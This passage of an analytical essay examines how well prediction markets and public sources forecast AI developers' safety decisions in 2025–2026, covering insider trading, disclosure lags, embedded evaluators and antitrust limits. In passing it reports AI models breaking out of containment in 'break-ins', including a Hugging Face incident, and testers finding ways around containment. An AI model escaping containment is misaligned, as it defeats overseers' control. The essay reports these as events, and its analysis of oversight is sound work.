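| OpenAI reports High CBRN risk | Up to 421, AI Digest | 30% | Yes, according to AI Digest | 0.49 |
| The same CBRN question | 9, Metaculus, July 2025 | 40% | Unresolved in July 2026 | 0.36 if Yes, 0.16 if No |
| OpenAI reports High risk for persuasion | Up to 421, AI Digest | 40% | Void | None |

The first two questions were easy, so the forecasts' tiny errors on them are little evidence of skill. The AI Digest questions were harder. On the three that the organisers resolved, the median forecasts scored 0.26 on average, slightly worse than the 0.25 from always answering 0.5. Three questions are too few to judge the forecasters, especially as they all resolved the same way and depended on the same company.

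Ten members of a Harvard student group, also forecasting on Metaculus, gave a 90% chance of Medium for hacking and a 65% chance of High for CBRN. Both forecasts were more accurate than the survey's if the CBRN answer was Yes.

Half of the survey's respondents expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2030, so they were hardly sceptical about AI. Epoch AI gives two reasons why their CBRN forecasts were too low. Respondents underestimated how much a model could help people with little training make a weapon, which was probably the main error. Some may also have thought OpenAI would be reluctant to report a high risk.

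Several Metaculus questions concern when a company will declare that its AI has reached a threshold, but hardly anyone has answered them. Metaculus' *When will OpenAI first report that an AI system has achieved* (2025) had one forecaster for hacking, who predicted April 2026 for High and April 2027 for Critical. OpenAI declared High in February 2026 and Critical on 1 September, so the second forecast was almost eight months too late. One person also forecast April 2026 for High biological and chemical risk, which OpenAI had declared before the end of 2025. The matching questions about Anthropic had two forecasters for its AI research levels and three for its CBRN level 4. Anthropic has since rebuilt the policy that defined those levels, so these questions may never get a clear answer.

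Public questions about safeguards or pauses are clearly rare, though nobody appears to have counted them against questions about release dates. According to the blog Planned Obsolescence, AI Digest's 2025 survey had five questions on benchmarks (standard tests of AI models), four on OpenAI's risk categories, one on revenue, one on public concern and none on pauses. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* lists the next survey's subjects as benchmarks, revenue, public opinion and uplift (how much AI speeds up people's work), so that survey seems to have dropped the risk categories. The suspicious bets on OpenAI that journalists have reported are about product launches and its chief executive's job. Release dates suit betting markets because launches are frequent and nobody disputes that a product is on sale.

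Other safety questions concern events years away. For example, 51 forecasters on Metaculus' *Will every frontier AI lab collaborate with at least one other* gave an 11% chance that every frontier developer would be working with another on safety research at the start of 2030. On a related question, forecasters gave a 75% chance that some frontier model will come out in 2029 without an outside evaluation. Neither forecast is much help in forecasting the next six months.

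### Grading "AI 2027"

The scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, also made predictions about AI companies, though as a single story rather than as probabilities. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), a self-assessment by the AI Futures Project, estimates that progress on measurable quantities ran at about 65% of the predicted pace in 2025. That figure is an average over categories. The average over the 15 individual predictions is 75%, but almost half of those predictions concern computing power.

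The headline figure combines what AI can do with what happens to the companies that make it.

| Subject | Predicted | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Capability: score on a test of fixing software faults, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Capability: length of coding task that AI can complete | Pace of 1 | 0.66 to 1.04, depending on which version of the forecast is used |
| Company: annual rate of revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
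| Company: valuation of $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Company: lead over the closest rivals | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

None of the company rows records a decision, since customers largely determine revenue, investors determine valuation, and a lead also depends on rivals. The grading covers few real decisions. It includes a very uncertain estimate that no leading company carried out a substantially larger training run than the one for GPT-4.5. Forgoing a larger run was partly a choice about spending. The grading also counts the prediction about biological weapons as on track, partly because OpenAI and Anthropic both raised their declared risk levels. The scenario's passages about 2025 contain no pause, delay or restricted launch. The 65% figure is therefore almost no evidence of how well the scenario's method predicts safety decisions.

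The prediction about the lead is the most useful for forecasting safety decisions, because a company's willingness to slow down may depend on how close its rivals are. A forecaster who relied on the scenario would have assumed that the leading company was months ahead of its rivals.

The authors graded their own predictions, some of which were vague enough to allow generous grades. For example, in the scenario companies updated their models "frequently", and a reader commented that nobody had defined the word.

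### Employees who know the answer

OpenAI dismissed an employee who had used confidential company information to bet on markets such as Polymarket. Fidji Simo, one of OpenAI's top executives, told staff about the dismissal in an internal message, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading*, which reproduces much of a WIRED report. OpenAI did not reveal the employee's name or the trades.

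WIRED also reported an analysis by the financial data company Unusual Whales, which flagged 77 positions in 60 Polymarket accounts since March 2023 as suspected insider trades on OpenAI. In the 40 hours before OpenAI launched its web browser, 13 accounts with no trading history bet $309,486 on the right outcome. In November 2023, two days after OpenAI's board removed Altman, a new account bet that he would return, made more than $16,000 and never bet again.

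The technology news outlet The Information described a similar case. In the week before OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December 2025, a handful of accounts bet that it would release a new language model by 13 December. Together, four of the accounts made over $13,000.

Trades like these can make a price more accurate. Suppose a contract on a launch by 13 December costs 0.40, and an employee who has seen the schedule buys until it costs 0.90. If the launch happens, the squared error of the price has fallen from 0.36 to 0.01, and anyone watching has learned something OpenAI meant to keep secret. Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI* reports that Polymarket's chief executive, Shayne Coplan, has praised this "financial incentive to divulge information to the market". But traders who keep losing to insiders may leave, and then fewer people will correct the price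 when no insider is trading.

Much of a price's accuracy seems to come from a small share of traders. *Information Leakage at Population Scale* (Nechepurenko, 2026) cites research which found that about 3% of Polymarket accounts, some 54,000, cause most of the movement of prices towards the truth. The same research identified only 1,950 accounts as possibly trading on secret information, so most of the well-informed traders are probably just good at forecasting.

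A flagged trade is not proof of insider trading. Unusual Whales looked at an account's age, its trading history and the size of its bet, and an enthusiast who opens an account after reading a rumour can look like an insider on all three. Suppose insiders make 50 of 1,000 bets on OpenAI. A filter that catches 40 of them and wrongly flags 4% of the other 950, or 38 bets, will flag 78 in total, and only about half will come from insiders. Luck can also make an account look skilled. Fan and colleagues tested 13,241 accounts for skill at predicting *when* events would happen, and about 1,030 passed a standard statistical test, but about 660 would have passed by chance alone.

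Investigators also have to show that the trade came before the news, which is difficult when the timing of the event is disputed. Nechepurenko examined 32 markets from publicly documented insider cases and could not classify 14 of them because their rules used vague words such as "strike" or "custody". The word "pause" would be at least as vague in a market on a developer's decision.

In 2026 American authorities began to prosecute people accused of using secret information to trade in betting markets. The National Law Review describes two cases in which the Department of Justice brought criminal charges and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates betting-market contracts, also sued. In April they accused a soldier of making about $410,000 by using classified information about the operation to capture Nicolás Maduro, Venezuela's president. In May they accused a Google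 engineer, Michele Spagnuolo, of making about $1.2 million from unreleased data on the year's most popular searches. Neither accusation concerns a decision on AI, but the CFTC's position that its anti-fraud rules cover trading on secret information would apply equally to an AI developer's employee who bets on a launch or a pause.

Kalshi's pause contract bars anyone with inside information about a pause from trading. If insiders obey, the contract's price can't reflect a pause that only they know about. OpenAI kept one of its July pauses from the public for about four weeks, and during that time even an efficient market without insiders could have relied only on hints. Enforcing the rule should therefore make the market fairer but its prices somewhat less accurate just before an announcement. A sudden jump in price should also become weaker evidence of a pause, because rumours will cause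 a larger share of the jumps.

### Whether it happens and when

A contract with a deadline combines the chance that something happens at all with the chance that it happens in time. Fan and colleagues separated the two by comparing contracts on the same event with different deadlines, which they call a deadline ladder. If π is the probability that the event happens by the last deadline, and G(d) is the probability that it happens by an earlier date d *given* that it happens by the last one, then

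price for date d = π × G(d).

On 21 February 2026, a week before the United States struck Iran, the Polymarket contract for a strike by 28 February cost 0.20 and the one for a strike by 31 December cost 0.75. Traders thought a strike by the end of the year was likely, but the prices implied only a 27% chance (0.20/0.75) that it would come by 28 February if it came that year.

The study covers 338 ladders on geopolitical conflicts. Only about one eighth of the information in the prices concerned timing, and most of that appeared on days when traders already thought the event was likely. Fan and colleagues also looked at 50 events that had at least two deadlines trading the day before the event. For 42 of them, at least one contract cost 0.50 or more, and the earliest deadline priced that high fell a median of 18 days after the event.

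Manifold's *When will an OpenAI model achieve a High risk level* is a ladder about a developer. It gave a 20% chance that OpenAI would declare High for AI self-improvement "before H2 2026", 43% before H2 2027 and 72% before H2 2030. The 72% sounds like a warning, but if the declaration comes by the last date, the prices imply only a 28% chance (0.20/0.72) that it comes by the first. (Traders could also read "before H2 2026" as before that half-year begins or before it ends, which moves every date by six months.)

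Using a forecast with a single deadline to estimate the chance of an event in a shorter period requires an assumption about timing. If a pause was equally likely on any day, Kalshi's 13% for a pause between June and the end of 2026 implies about a 4% chance in the first two months. A forecaster who wanted a number for July and August should have started from 4% and adjusted for any signs of trouble.

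Readers can use the same assumption to tell whether forecasters have changed their minds or a forecast has fallen only because less time remains. The Metaculus median for a pause before 2026 was 4.0% in January 2025. With a constant daily chance, it would have fallen to about 2.2% by mid-June, close to the actual figure of 2.5%. By October it would have fallen to about 0.9%, but the actual figure was 0.1%, so forecasters had become more confident that no pause would come before 2026. They were apparently right, but the forecast covered only the rest of 2025, and at least one developer paused within a year of it.

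Markets give earlier warning of scheduled events than of unscheduled ones. One day before each event, Polymarket's prices were on the right side of 0.50 for all 51 central-bank decisions in the study, but for only 56% of the geopolitical events. The median price was 0.97 for talks and calls and 0.32 for military strikes. Nobody has repeated the study for AI companies. A launch that a company has already announced is probably like a central-bank meeting, and a pause after an unexpected break-in is more like a strike. If so, markets would be least useful for the decisions that are hardest to forecast by other means.

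Polymarket's measure of accuracy hides this problem. It counts a price as correct if it was on the right side of 0.50, and 74% of its markets resolve as No, so someone who always predicted No would be right 74% of the time. Fan and colleagues recommend reporting recall, which is, among events that happened, the share that had been priced at 0.50 or higher beforehand.

They also tested warnings that an event would happen within seven days. Using the whole ladder with an alarm level of 0.50, 44.5% of the warnings were right, compared with 24.1% for a single contract. But the ladder detected only 18.8% of the events, compared with 43.5% for the single contract. An alarm level of 0.50 would be far too high for the hospital in the earlier example, which should prepare at a probability of 1 in 10 or less.

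### Forecasts that change the decision

A public forecast of a decision can affect that decision, because the people making it can see the forecast. In one of the earlier examples, a company does better by holding back only if it puts the probability that its rival will hold back above 0.8. If two such companies both take that probability from a market, they both hold back at a price of 0.85 and both race at 0.70. A small price movement across 0.8 could therefore change both decisions, even though neither company has learned anything about the other's plans.

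A public forecast can also prevent the outcome it predicts. If a market puts the probability of a release with weak safeguards at 80%, officials may intervene and the company may strengthen the safeguards. The forecast would then have a squared error of 0.64, even though it may have done more good than an accurate forecast that nobody noticed.

*Price as Focal Point* (Nechepurenko, 2026) argues that such effects should be strongest when the price is public, people trust it, the change lasts, and those who see it are trying to coordinate. Its examples come from the 2024 American presidential election. Polymarket's odds that Joe Biden would withdraw rose from about 19% before his debate with Donald Trump to roughly 50% the next day, and entered discussions among donors and journalists. Nechepurenko doesn't claim that the odds caused the alarm in Biden's party, and notes that studies of how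 public forecasts affect behaviour have mixed results. The effect seems weaker on voters than on political insiders.

There is a model of the mechanism and some suggestive cases, but nobody appears to have shown that a market price changed an AI developer's safety decision. Such an effect is plausible, because OpenAI hurried ChatGPT's release because of a rumour about Anthropic, and a price is easier to check than a rumour. But a price is also easy to distort when few people trade. A company that wanted its rivals to expect a delay could buy Yes shares in a small market on whether its own launch will be late. This would cost far less than a real delay, though the company would risk the charges that prosecutors now bring. Rivals should give such a price little weight unless many independent traders have money in the market.

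## What outsiders cannot see

A market price can't reflect much more than its traders know, and most of them read the same public documents as everyone else. In August 2026 those documents included a report by Anthropic on the risks from its own models. METR later compared it with a private version and other internal data, and concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. METR was referring to how much faster Anthropic's models were improving than before. METR published its findings in November, so until then a forecaster who relied on the August report would have underestimated the acceleration.

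### Where outsiders get their information

The table lists the main sources and shows whether each gives outsiders information about a rival's capabilities, its knowledge of its own models, or its intentions. The delays are rough judgements.

| Source | Informs | When it arrives | How the company can shape it |
|---|---|---|---|
| System cards | Capability | At launch or announcement | Chooses the tests and comparisons |
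| Risk reports | Capability, information | Every few months | Can keep a fuller private version |
| Legally required disclosures | Information | On a schedule, or after a launch or incident | Chooses the wording; some details go only to regulators |
| Share-offering filings | Intention, and ability to afford a delay | At the listing, then quarterly | Buries likely problems among unlikely ones |
| Job moves and vacancies | Intention | Weeks to months | Confidentiality terms; adverts cost little |
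| Data-centre imagery | Capability | Months before the computers run | Hardly at all |
| Leaks | All three | Sometimes before the decision | Can punish leakers, or leak on purpose |
| Whistleblowers and lawsuits | Information | Months or years | Can discourage staff from speaking |
| Outside evaluators | Capability, information | Weeks to months | Chooses them, limits their access, removes passages |

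System cards depend on what the company decides to measure. The card for Claude Mythos Preview put the model ahead on 17 of 18 benchmarks. But R&D World's *Claude Mythos leads 17 of 18 benchmarks Anthropic measured* reports that Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute noticed the card gave no false-alarm rate for the software flaws the model found. The article also cites Anthropic's status page, which showed that the site had been up 98.73% of the time over 90 days, or about 27 hours of outages. R&D World took this as a sign that a shortage of computing power had also influenced the restricted launch. That gives some support to the third explanation in the earlier table of hypotheses, though websites fail for many other reasons.

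Risk reports contain more of the company's own reasoning, which may be poor. METR (2026) reviewed the section on AI research in Anthropic's February report and found that it didn't adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a small and badly framed staff survey. Poor reasoning matters less for forecasting than for safety, because a company acts on what it believes, and so even a mistaken report can help predict its next decision.

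Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues write in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act (in force from January 2027) and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI all require developers to report on risks from models they use internally. They recommend that companies report signs of possible insider threats to regulators in confidence and omit them from the public summary. The two state laws exempt companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue, Lawfare reports, but the leading American developers earn far more than that.

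A developer that sells shares to the American public has to describe the risks to its business, and investors can sue if it misleads them. Its filings should therefore be fairly reliable on cash, debts and contracts for computing power, which determine how long a delay it can afford. They are less useful for predicting whether it will delay. Lawyers list every risk they can think of, so a warning that safety problems might postpone a model hardly changes the probability of a delay.

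Satellite images of data centres are hard to fake and arrive early, but they show only how much computing power a company will have. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused Anthropic's acceleration, so someone who watched only the data centres would have missed that acceleration.

Leaks and former employees can reveal a developer's intentions, but their value to a forecaster depends on when the information appears. In mid-October, a month after Altman's pledge on embedded evaluators, Reuters reported that both OpenAI and Anthropic had sought significant control over what such evaluators could publish, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. A forecaster who read this had about five weeks to lower the probability that OpenAI would keep the promise in full. After OpenAI had announced the terms, Mikita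 Balesni, a safety researcher it had dismissed, gave a more direct account, reported by Mowshowitz, of auditors haggling with the company over small improvements in access.

Fear of punishment makes such accounts rarer. The Future of Life Institute rates Meta's written whistleblowing policy as reasonable but says the company undermines it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement. Courts can force companies to disclose some of what employees don't say. In November California sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general called the Hugging Face break-in one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The state has yet to prove this. If the claim is roughly right, and most of the 80 incidents led to no pause, incidents predict pauses much less reliably than the few famous cases suggest.

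### Why models used only inside a company are the largest gap

Most of what outsiders learn about a model comes from its release. The company publishes a system card, customers find the model's faults, and independent researchers test it. While a model stays inside the company, outsiders usually get none of this.

*Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) reports that OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before releasing it. Maheshwari and colleagues report that Anthropic used Mythos Preview internally for at least six weeks before announcing it. The gap may grow as models become more useful for AI research. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews with researchers about what companies would do with models capable of such work. Of the 20 who gave a clear answer, half expected companies to keep the models internal and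 a fifth expected a public release. One thought companies would keep their best model and sell cheaper ones trained to imitate it, in which case outsiders could learn even less about the best model from the public ones. Others pointed to opposing pressures, such as the need for revenue, leaks and a habit of boasting. These are guesses from a small group of people who know the industry.

METR has made the best measurement of the gap so far, using data that Anthropic showed it between 12 August and 29 October 2026. Anthropic had three unreleased models, known as Models 2, 3 and 4. It finished training Model 2 in July, Model 3 in August or September, and Model 4 in September or October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* In the system card for the smaller Haiku 5.5, Anthropic had estimated that its models were improving at 1.7 times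 the earlier rate. METR's estimate, which included newer unreleased models, was 1.9 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

The difference between 1.7 and 1.9 is small compared with the uncertainty, since METR's 95% interval ran from 1.5 to 2.8. The unreleased models matter more for the shape of the trend. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone who looked only at public models could still argue that Mythos was a single jump and that the pace had otherwise not changed, an argument that fails once the internal models are included.

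Anthropic's employees described a far larger gap. Those using the best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average, double what staff had reported for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treated these informal polls as very weak evidence, because respondents put little effort into their answers and speeding up one person's work doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

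Internal use hides what a company knows and intends, as well as what its models can do. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) made the admittedly speculative argument that companies may test internal systems less thoroughly and so discover their faults only after something goes wrong. The break-ins of 2026 fit that argument. A company can also change how it uses a model internally without telling anyone. Outsiders know that Anthropic waits 14 days before using new models for research because Anthropic chose to announce it.

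Current law does not ensure that outsiders learn how companies use their models internally. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) finds that the rules blur the line between research, which is exempt, and deployment, which is not, so a company may be able to treat a model that does daily work as a research project. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) proposes a definition that would count any model doing privileged work inside a company, such as AI research or maintaining core systems, as internally deployed, even if the public could use it too. Reports using this definition would be more useful to a forecaster, because a company loses more by pausing models that are helping to build their successors.

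### Why silence is weak evidence

Suppose a forecaster gives a 0.20 probability that a developer has delayed its next training run. Only 20% of such delays would become public within the forecast window. False reports of a delay also appear in 10% of cases where there is none, for instance because a journalist has confused two models. The window closes without any report.

In 100 such situations, 20 developers would have delayed, and 16 of them would have kept it quiet. Of the 80 that had not delayed, 72 would have had no false report of a delay. An outsider would therefore hear nothing in 88 situations, 16 of which involve a delay, so hearing nothing lowers the probability of a delay only from 0.20 to 0.18. If 90% of delays became public, hearing nothing would lower it to 0.03.

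A report would raise the probability only to 0.33, because four reports would be true and eight false. Both results depend on the invented figure of 20%, but the long disclosure lags in 2026, such as the one for Anthropic's April freeze, make a low figure plausible.

Repeating the calculation each week overstates the evidence against a delay, because the weeks are not independent. A company that hid a delay in January probably has the same reasons to hide it in February, so ten quiet weeks are not enough to conclude that a delay is very unlikely.

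An agreement can also allow a developer's decision to stay secret. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all let METR examine their best internal models for the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Any participant could withdraw without METR disclosing it. xAI is missing from the report, and readers can't tell whether it refused, withdrew partway through or was never invited.

### Why rivals cannot simply ask

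A developer could ask a competitor when it will launch or whether it would join a pause, but the developer's lawyers would probably object. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, forbids companies from making agreements that restrain trade. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, explains that courts normally condemn agreements to fix prices, divide markets or restrict output without considering their benefits. They judge most other agreements by weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. A joint pause could count as an agreement to restrict output.

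Felstead examines four arrangements that Alaga and Schuett proposed in 2023 for pausing when a model fails a test of dangerous abilities:

- Each company decides for itself, perhaps under public pressure. This carries little legal risk, because there is no agreement.
- The companies sign a contract to pause together, which carries a considerable risk of automatic condemnation.
- Each company separately hires the same auditor and promises to pause if the auditor reports a failure at any of them. This may still work like a restriction on output, but the companies could argue that an independent auditor with objective tests deserves the more lenient treatment.
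- A law requires the pause, in which case obeying it breaks no competition rule.

Competitors can get into legal trouble by exchanging information, even if they don't promise to pause. Lawyers generally worry most about future prices, launch dates and production plans, because competitors who know these can coordinate without a contract. They tend to be more comfortable with safety methods, accounts of past incidents, and old or combined figures collected by a third party. The test OpenAI and Anthropic carried out in 2025 was the safer kind of exchange. Each company ran its own safety evaluations on the other's public models, so neither learned what the other was about to release.

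In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, announced an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. xAI is not a member. Felstead found very few public details of how the agreement works. A warning passed through the forum might let a member guess that a rival has a powerful new model, but there is no public sign that members exchange launch dates or plans to pause.

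The legal danger may be smaller than the companies think, since nobody appears to have brought a case over a shared safety measure in AI. But Felstead argues that the fear of a case alone discourages cooperation, and Anthropic has asked the government for guidance on what it may do. So a developer's staff, like outsiders, have to predict what rivals will do largely from the sources in the table, with some help from people they have hired from them.

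### Statements with several audiences

Companies that can't safely discuss their plans with rivals in private can still announce them publicly, but then regulators, recruits and investors hear them too, and each audience gives a company a reason to exaggerate. A company may overstate its speed to discourage a rival from competing or to impress investors, or overstate its caution to persuade a rival to slow down, to head off regulation, or to attract researchers who worry about AI.

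Amodei writes that when a candidate accepts a job at Anthropic because of one of its responsible practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few candidates do so, he says, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. This is his own account, and it flatters his company. If it is accurate, a developer can sincerely adopt a safety practice and still advertise it to influence competitors, so evidence of a strategic motive doesn't prove that the practice is empty.

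A forecaster can allow for exaggeration by treating a company's public statement like any other indicator. Suppose 80% of companies about to delay a launch say publicly that they will take all the time they need, and so do 60% of companies about to launch on schedule. The statement then raises the probability of delay only from 0.20 to 0.25. A warning to shareholders that a product will be late deserves more weight, because it tends to lower the share price and a false one could lead to a lawsuit.

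### Evaluators inside the companies

Embedded evaluators are supposed to reduce this dependence on what companies say about themselves. Since October, six METR employees have had office space at Anthropic and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk-assessment teams. CNA reports that they can't access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and practices, but it can remove passages in narrowly defined categories. METR can publicly object to a removal without revealing the removed content. Another evaluator, SecureBio, has narrower access and needs approval to publish.

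Anthropic withholds the architecture partly because evaluators may also work for other companies, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. Even METR researchers who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects can't see the embedded team's work. OpenAI has since engaged METR too, so METR may soon know more about each company than its rival does. These barriers keep METR from passing information between the two companies, which protects trade secrets and probably reduces the antitrust risk.

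The terms at OpenAI are tighter. Apollo Research, one of its four assessors, has six people there for four months. They may publish what an employee tells them only if OpenAI formally confirms it or they can establish it independently. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts them, they must involve the company before any substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). No assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. Another assessor, Transluce, has six weeks and can't tell the public its results on internal-only models, which outsiders know least about.

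The public may not see much of what an evaluator finds. In its earlier investigation at Anthropic, METR interviewed about 15 key employees and submitted a report of roughly 100 pages. Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish as saying that the details were commercially sensitive and that they could show other developers how to go faster. Either reason alone would have led to much the same redactions, so a reader can't tell which mattered more.

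The published version was still useful to forecasters. Ajeya Cotra of METR read it alongside Anthropic's safety policy and thought the company had already crossed the policy's threshold for "dramatic acceleration". McCandlish announced that Anthropic would soon publish its own assessment against the policy, along with new safety measures. Anyone following the company on 5 November therefore had reason to expect some safety decision within weeks, though not any particular one.

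Reporting duties would cover more companies but provide information later. Under a law that Anthropic has proposed, developers would issue a risk report at least every six months and tell a government agency about serious security incidents within 15 days, according to The Decoder. If decisions fall at random between six-monthly reports, the average decision would go unreported for three months, half the length of the longest forecast considered here. Incident reports would arrive soon enough, but rivals would benefit only if the agency shared them. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* would make the risk reports public, so rivals could read those. Government evaluators can also be slow to publish. OpenAI worked with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation on the security of its ChatGPT Agent in July 2025 and described the results that September in *Working with US CAISI and UK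 AISI* (2025).

Regulators and evaluators can therefore learn much more than rivals can. This may be partly a good thing, because in some of the formal models closely matched developers take less care once they know each other's strength. METR deliberately avoided inviting comparisons between the four companies in its report. But a developer deciding whether to slow down also needs to know whether its rival is keeping its promises, and Mowshowitz notes that none of the four assessments at OpenAI covers that.

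## A worked forecast for October and November 2026

Nobody published the forecast below on 1 October 2026. It is a reconstruction, written with the outcomes known, of what a forecaster could have concluded that day from public information. It asks three questions, each with a deadline of 30 November:

- Will Anthropic announce that, for safety reasons, it has delayed or paused frontier training or the general release of a frontier model?
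- Will Google announce such a delay or pause?
- Will OpenAI announce that it has resumed the training it paused in September?

Any public document from the company can serve as the announcement. A staged launch doesn't count as a delay if the company has already promised wider access, and neither does an account of a delay that has ended. For OpenAI, "resumed" means that reinforcement learning on its most capable models has restarted at any scale. The term needs a definition because in August the company ended one pause while its largest planned runs stayed on hold, as Fortune reported.

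Someone who knows the answers can easily choose numbers that score well, so the main likelihoods come from fixed rules. These rules can't remove hindsight from the choice of questions or of comparable past events.

### Setting the likelihoods by rule

For Anthropic and Google, the rule starts from n, the number of comparable announcements each company made in the 122 days from June to September. The chance of at least one more in the next 61 days is

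1 − exp(−(n + 0.5)/2).

The added half keeps the chance above zero for a company that has made no such announcement. Dividing by 2 converts a count for 122 days into an expected number for 61 days. If events arrive independently and at a constant rate, the chance of none is exp(−x), where x is the expected number. The formula subtracts this from 1 to get the chance of at least one.

Anthropic made two comparable announcements, the restriction of Mythos 5 in June and the pause in higher-risk training environments on 31 August. Its pause in hacking tests does not count, because it concerned neither training nor release. With n = 2, the likelihood is 0.71. Anthropic's policy would have suggested a lower number, since the policy now commits the company to pausing only if it has a significant lead.

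Google gets n = 0 and a likelihood of 0.22, but the zero is debatable. On 30 September, *Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced Google's new flagship model, which only selected cyber defenders could use at first. Google gave a safety reason for limiting access, saying that releasing such a model safely required a phased approach, according to The Free Press Journal's *Google Begins Phased Rollout Of Gemini 4 Argon, Starting With Cyber Defenders*. The launch falls outside the definition only because Google promised wider access "as soon as possible". If it counts, n = 1 and the likelihood is 0.53.

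Google had already dropped an earlier model, Gemini 3.5 Pro, which its chief executive had originally promised for June (Khaleej Times, *Google announces Gemini 4 flagship AI model after months of delays*, 2026). That decision doesn't count, because Google gave no safety reason.

The OpenAI forecast is based on the lengths of four earlier pauses that were public by 1 October. OpenAI's summer training pause lasted two weeks, and the hold on its largest run lasted at most 39 days if it began after the Hugging Face incident. Anthropic paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, and in the spring it froze changes to its main ones for about a month. All four pauses seem to have ended within six weeks, and the September pause would be about ten weeks old by 30 November. Adding half a case to each side, as the other rule does, gives a (4 + 0.5)/(4 + 1) = 0.90 chance that OpenAI resumes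 in time. OpenAI might not announce this in time, so a five-point deduction, set by judgement, lowers the forecast to 0.85.

### The courses of action

| Company | Course of action by 30 November | Likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Announces a delay or pause in training, with or without a hold on releases (most likely) | 0.46 |
| | Announces only a hold on general release | 0.25 |
| | Announces neither and keeps its safeguards | 0.27 |
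| | Announces neither and releases a model with weaker safeguards (most dangerous) | 0.02 |
| Google | Opens Argon to the public with safeguards and announces no new delay (most likely) | 0.70 |
| | Announces a safety-related delay or pause | 0.22 |
| | Keeps Argon restricted without announcing a delay | 0.06 |
| | Opens Argon with weaker safeguards than it promised (most dangerous) | 0.02 |
| OpenAI | Resumes with stronger containment and announces it (most likely) | 0.83 |
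| | Resumes without stronger containment and announces it (most dangerous) | 0.02 |
| | Resumes but does not announce it in time | 0.05 |
| | Is still paused | 0.10 |

"Most dangerous" here means most dangerous to the public. Anthropic's two past announcements included one of each kind, so each kind gets half the expected number. The chance of a training delay is therefore 1 − exp(−0.625), or 0.46. The other splits of each company's total are judgements.

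| Company | Confidence | Indicators | Trigger point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Low | Share-offering documents describe a delay as already decided; a model upgrade arrives on schedule | Anthropic discloses a new break-in by its models: move to 0.85 |
| Google | Low | Argon opens to paying developers; government testers ask for more time | Google discloses a new break-in by Gemini: move to 0.40 |
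| OpenAI | Moderate | OpenAI describes repaired containment; outside testers find a way around it | A rival puts a comparable model on general sale: move to 0.90 |

Confidence is low for Anthropic and Google because a count of two or zero is weak evidence about either company. It is moderate for OpenAI because the four earlier pauses are consistent with each other, though they come from only two companies and probably share some causes.

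The choice of share-offering documents as an indicator may reflect hindsight. Anthropic's plans for a listing were public by September, so a careful forecaster could have thought of this indicator, but many wouldn't have.

### What Anthropic did

On 30 November Amodei published the second part of *We Must Pace the Frontier*. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the passage that settles the question. Anthropic had "recently decided" to require higher standards of alignment and security for its next generation of models, so it delayed pretraining, the first stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei wrote that neither an incident nor a credible concern about one had caused the delay.

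According to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026), Anthropic also paused general release of new frontier models until it had better classifiers for detecting misuse. It limited internal use of one frontier model pending more tests. It was moving more than 100 technical employees from capabilities work to alignment, security and related projects, after moving dozens in the preceding months. Smaller-scale research continued, and Amodei expected it to make up some, but far from all, of the lost time.

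Most of the essay is about legislation. Amodei proposes mandatory risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, limits to stop AI from building its successors without human involvement, and controls on the pace of development. One of these limits is a compulsory wait of 60 to 90 days before a company uses a new model to help build the next one. Anthropic is voluntarily trying the idea with a 14-day wait. If Congress made such a wait compulsory, forecasters would no longer have to predict whether each developer would choose to adopt one.

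Anthropic had disclosed the training delay five weeks earlier. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that the company's prospectus, filed on 26 October, listed it among the risk factors. Companies usually warn only that they *might* delay a model, but Anthropic wrote that it had recently chosen to delay pretraining a new frontier model "for more than a month" to protect its weights from theft.

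A forecaster who missed the filing would have done worse by following the advice to keep reviewing the forecast. On the evening of 29 November, with one day left, the same formula gives 1 − exp(−2.5/122), or 0.02. Given the essay, that forecast would have had a squared error of 0.96. The other indicator would also have been misleading, because Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November with no public sign of a hold.

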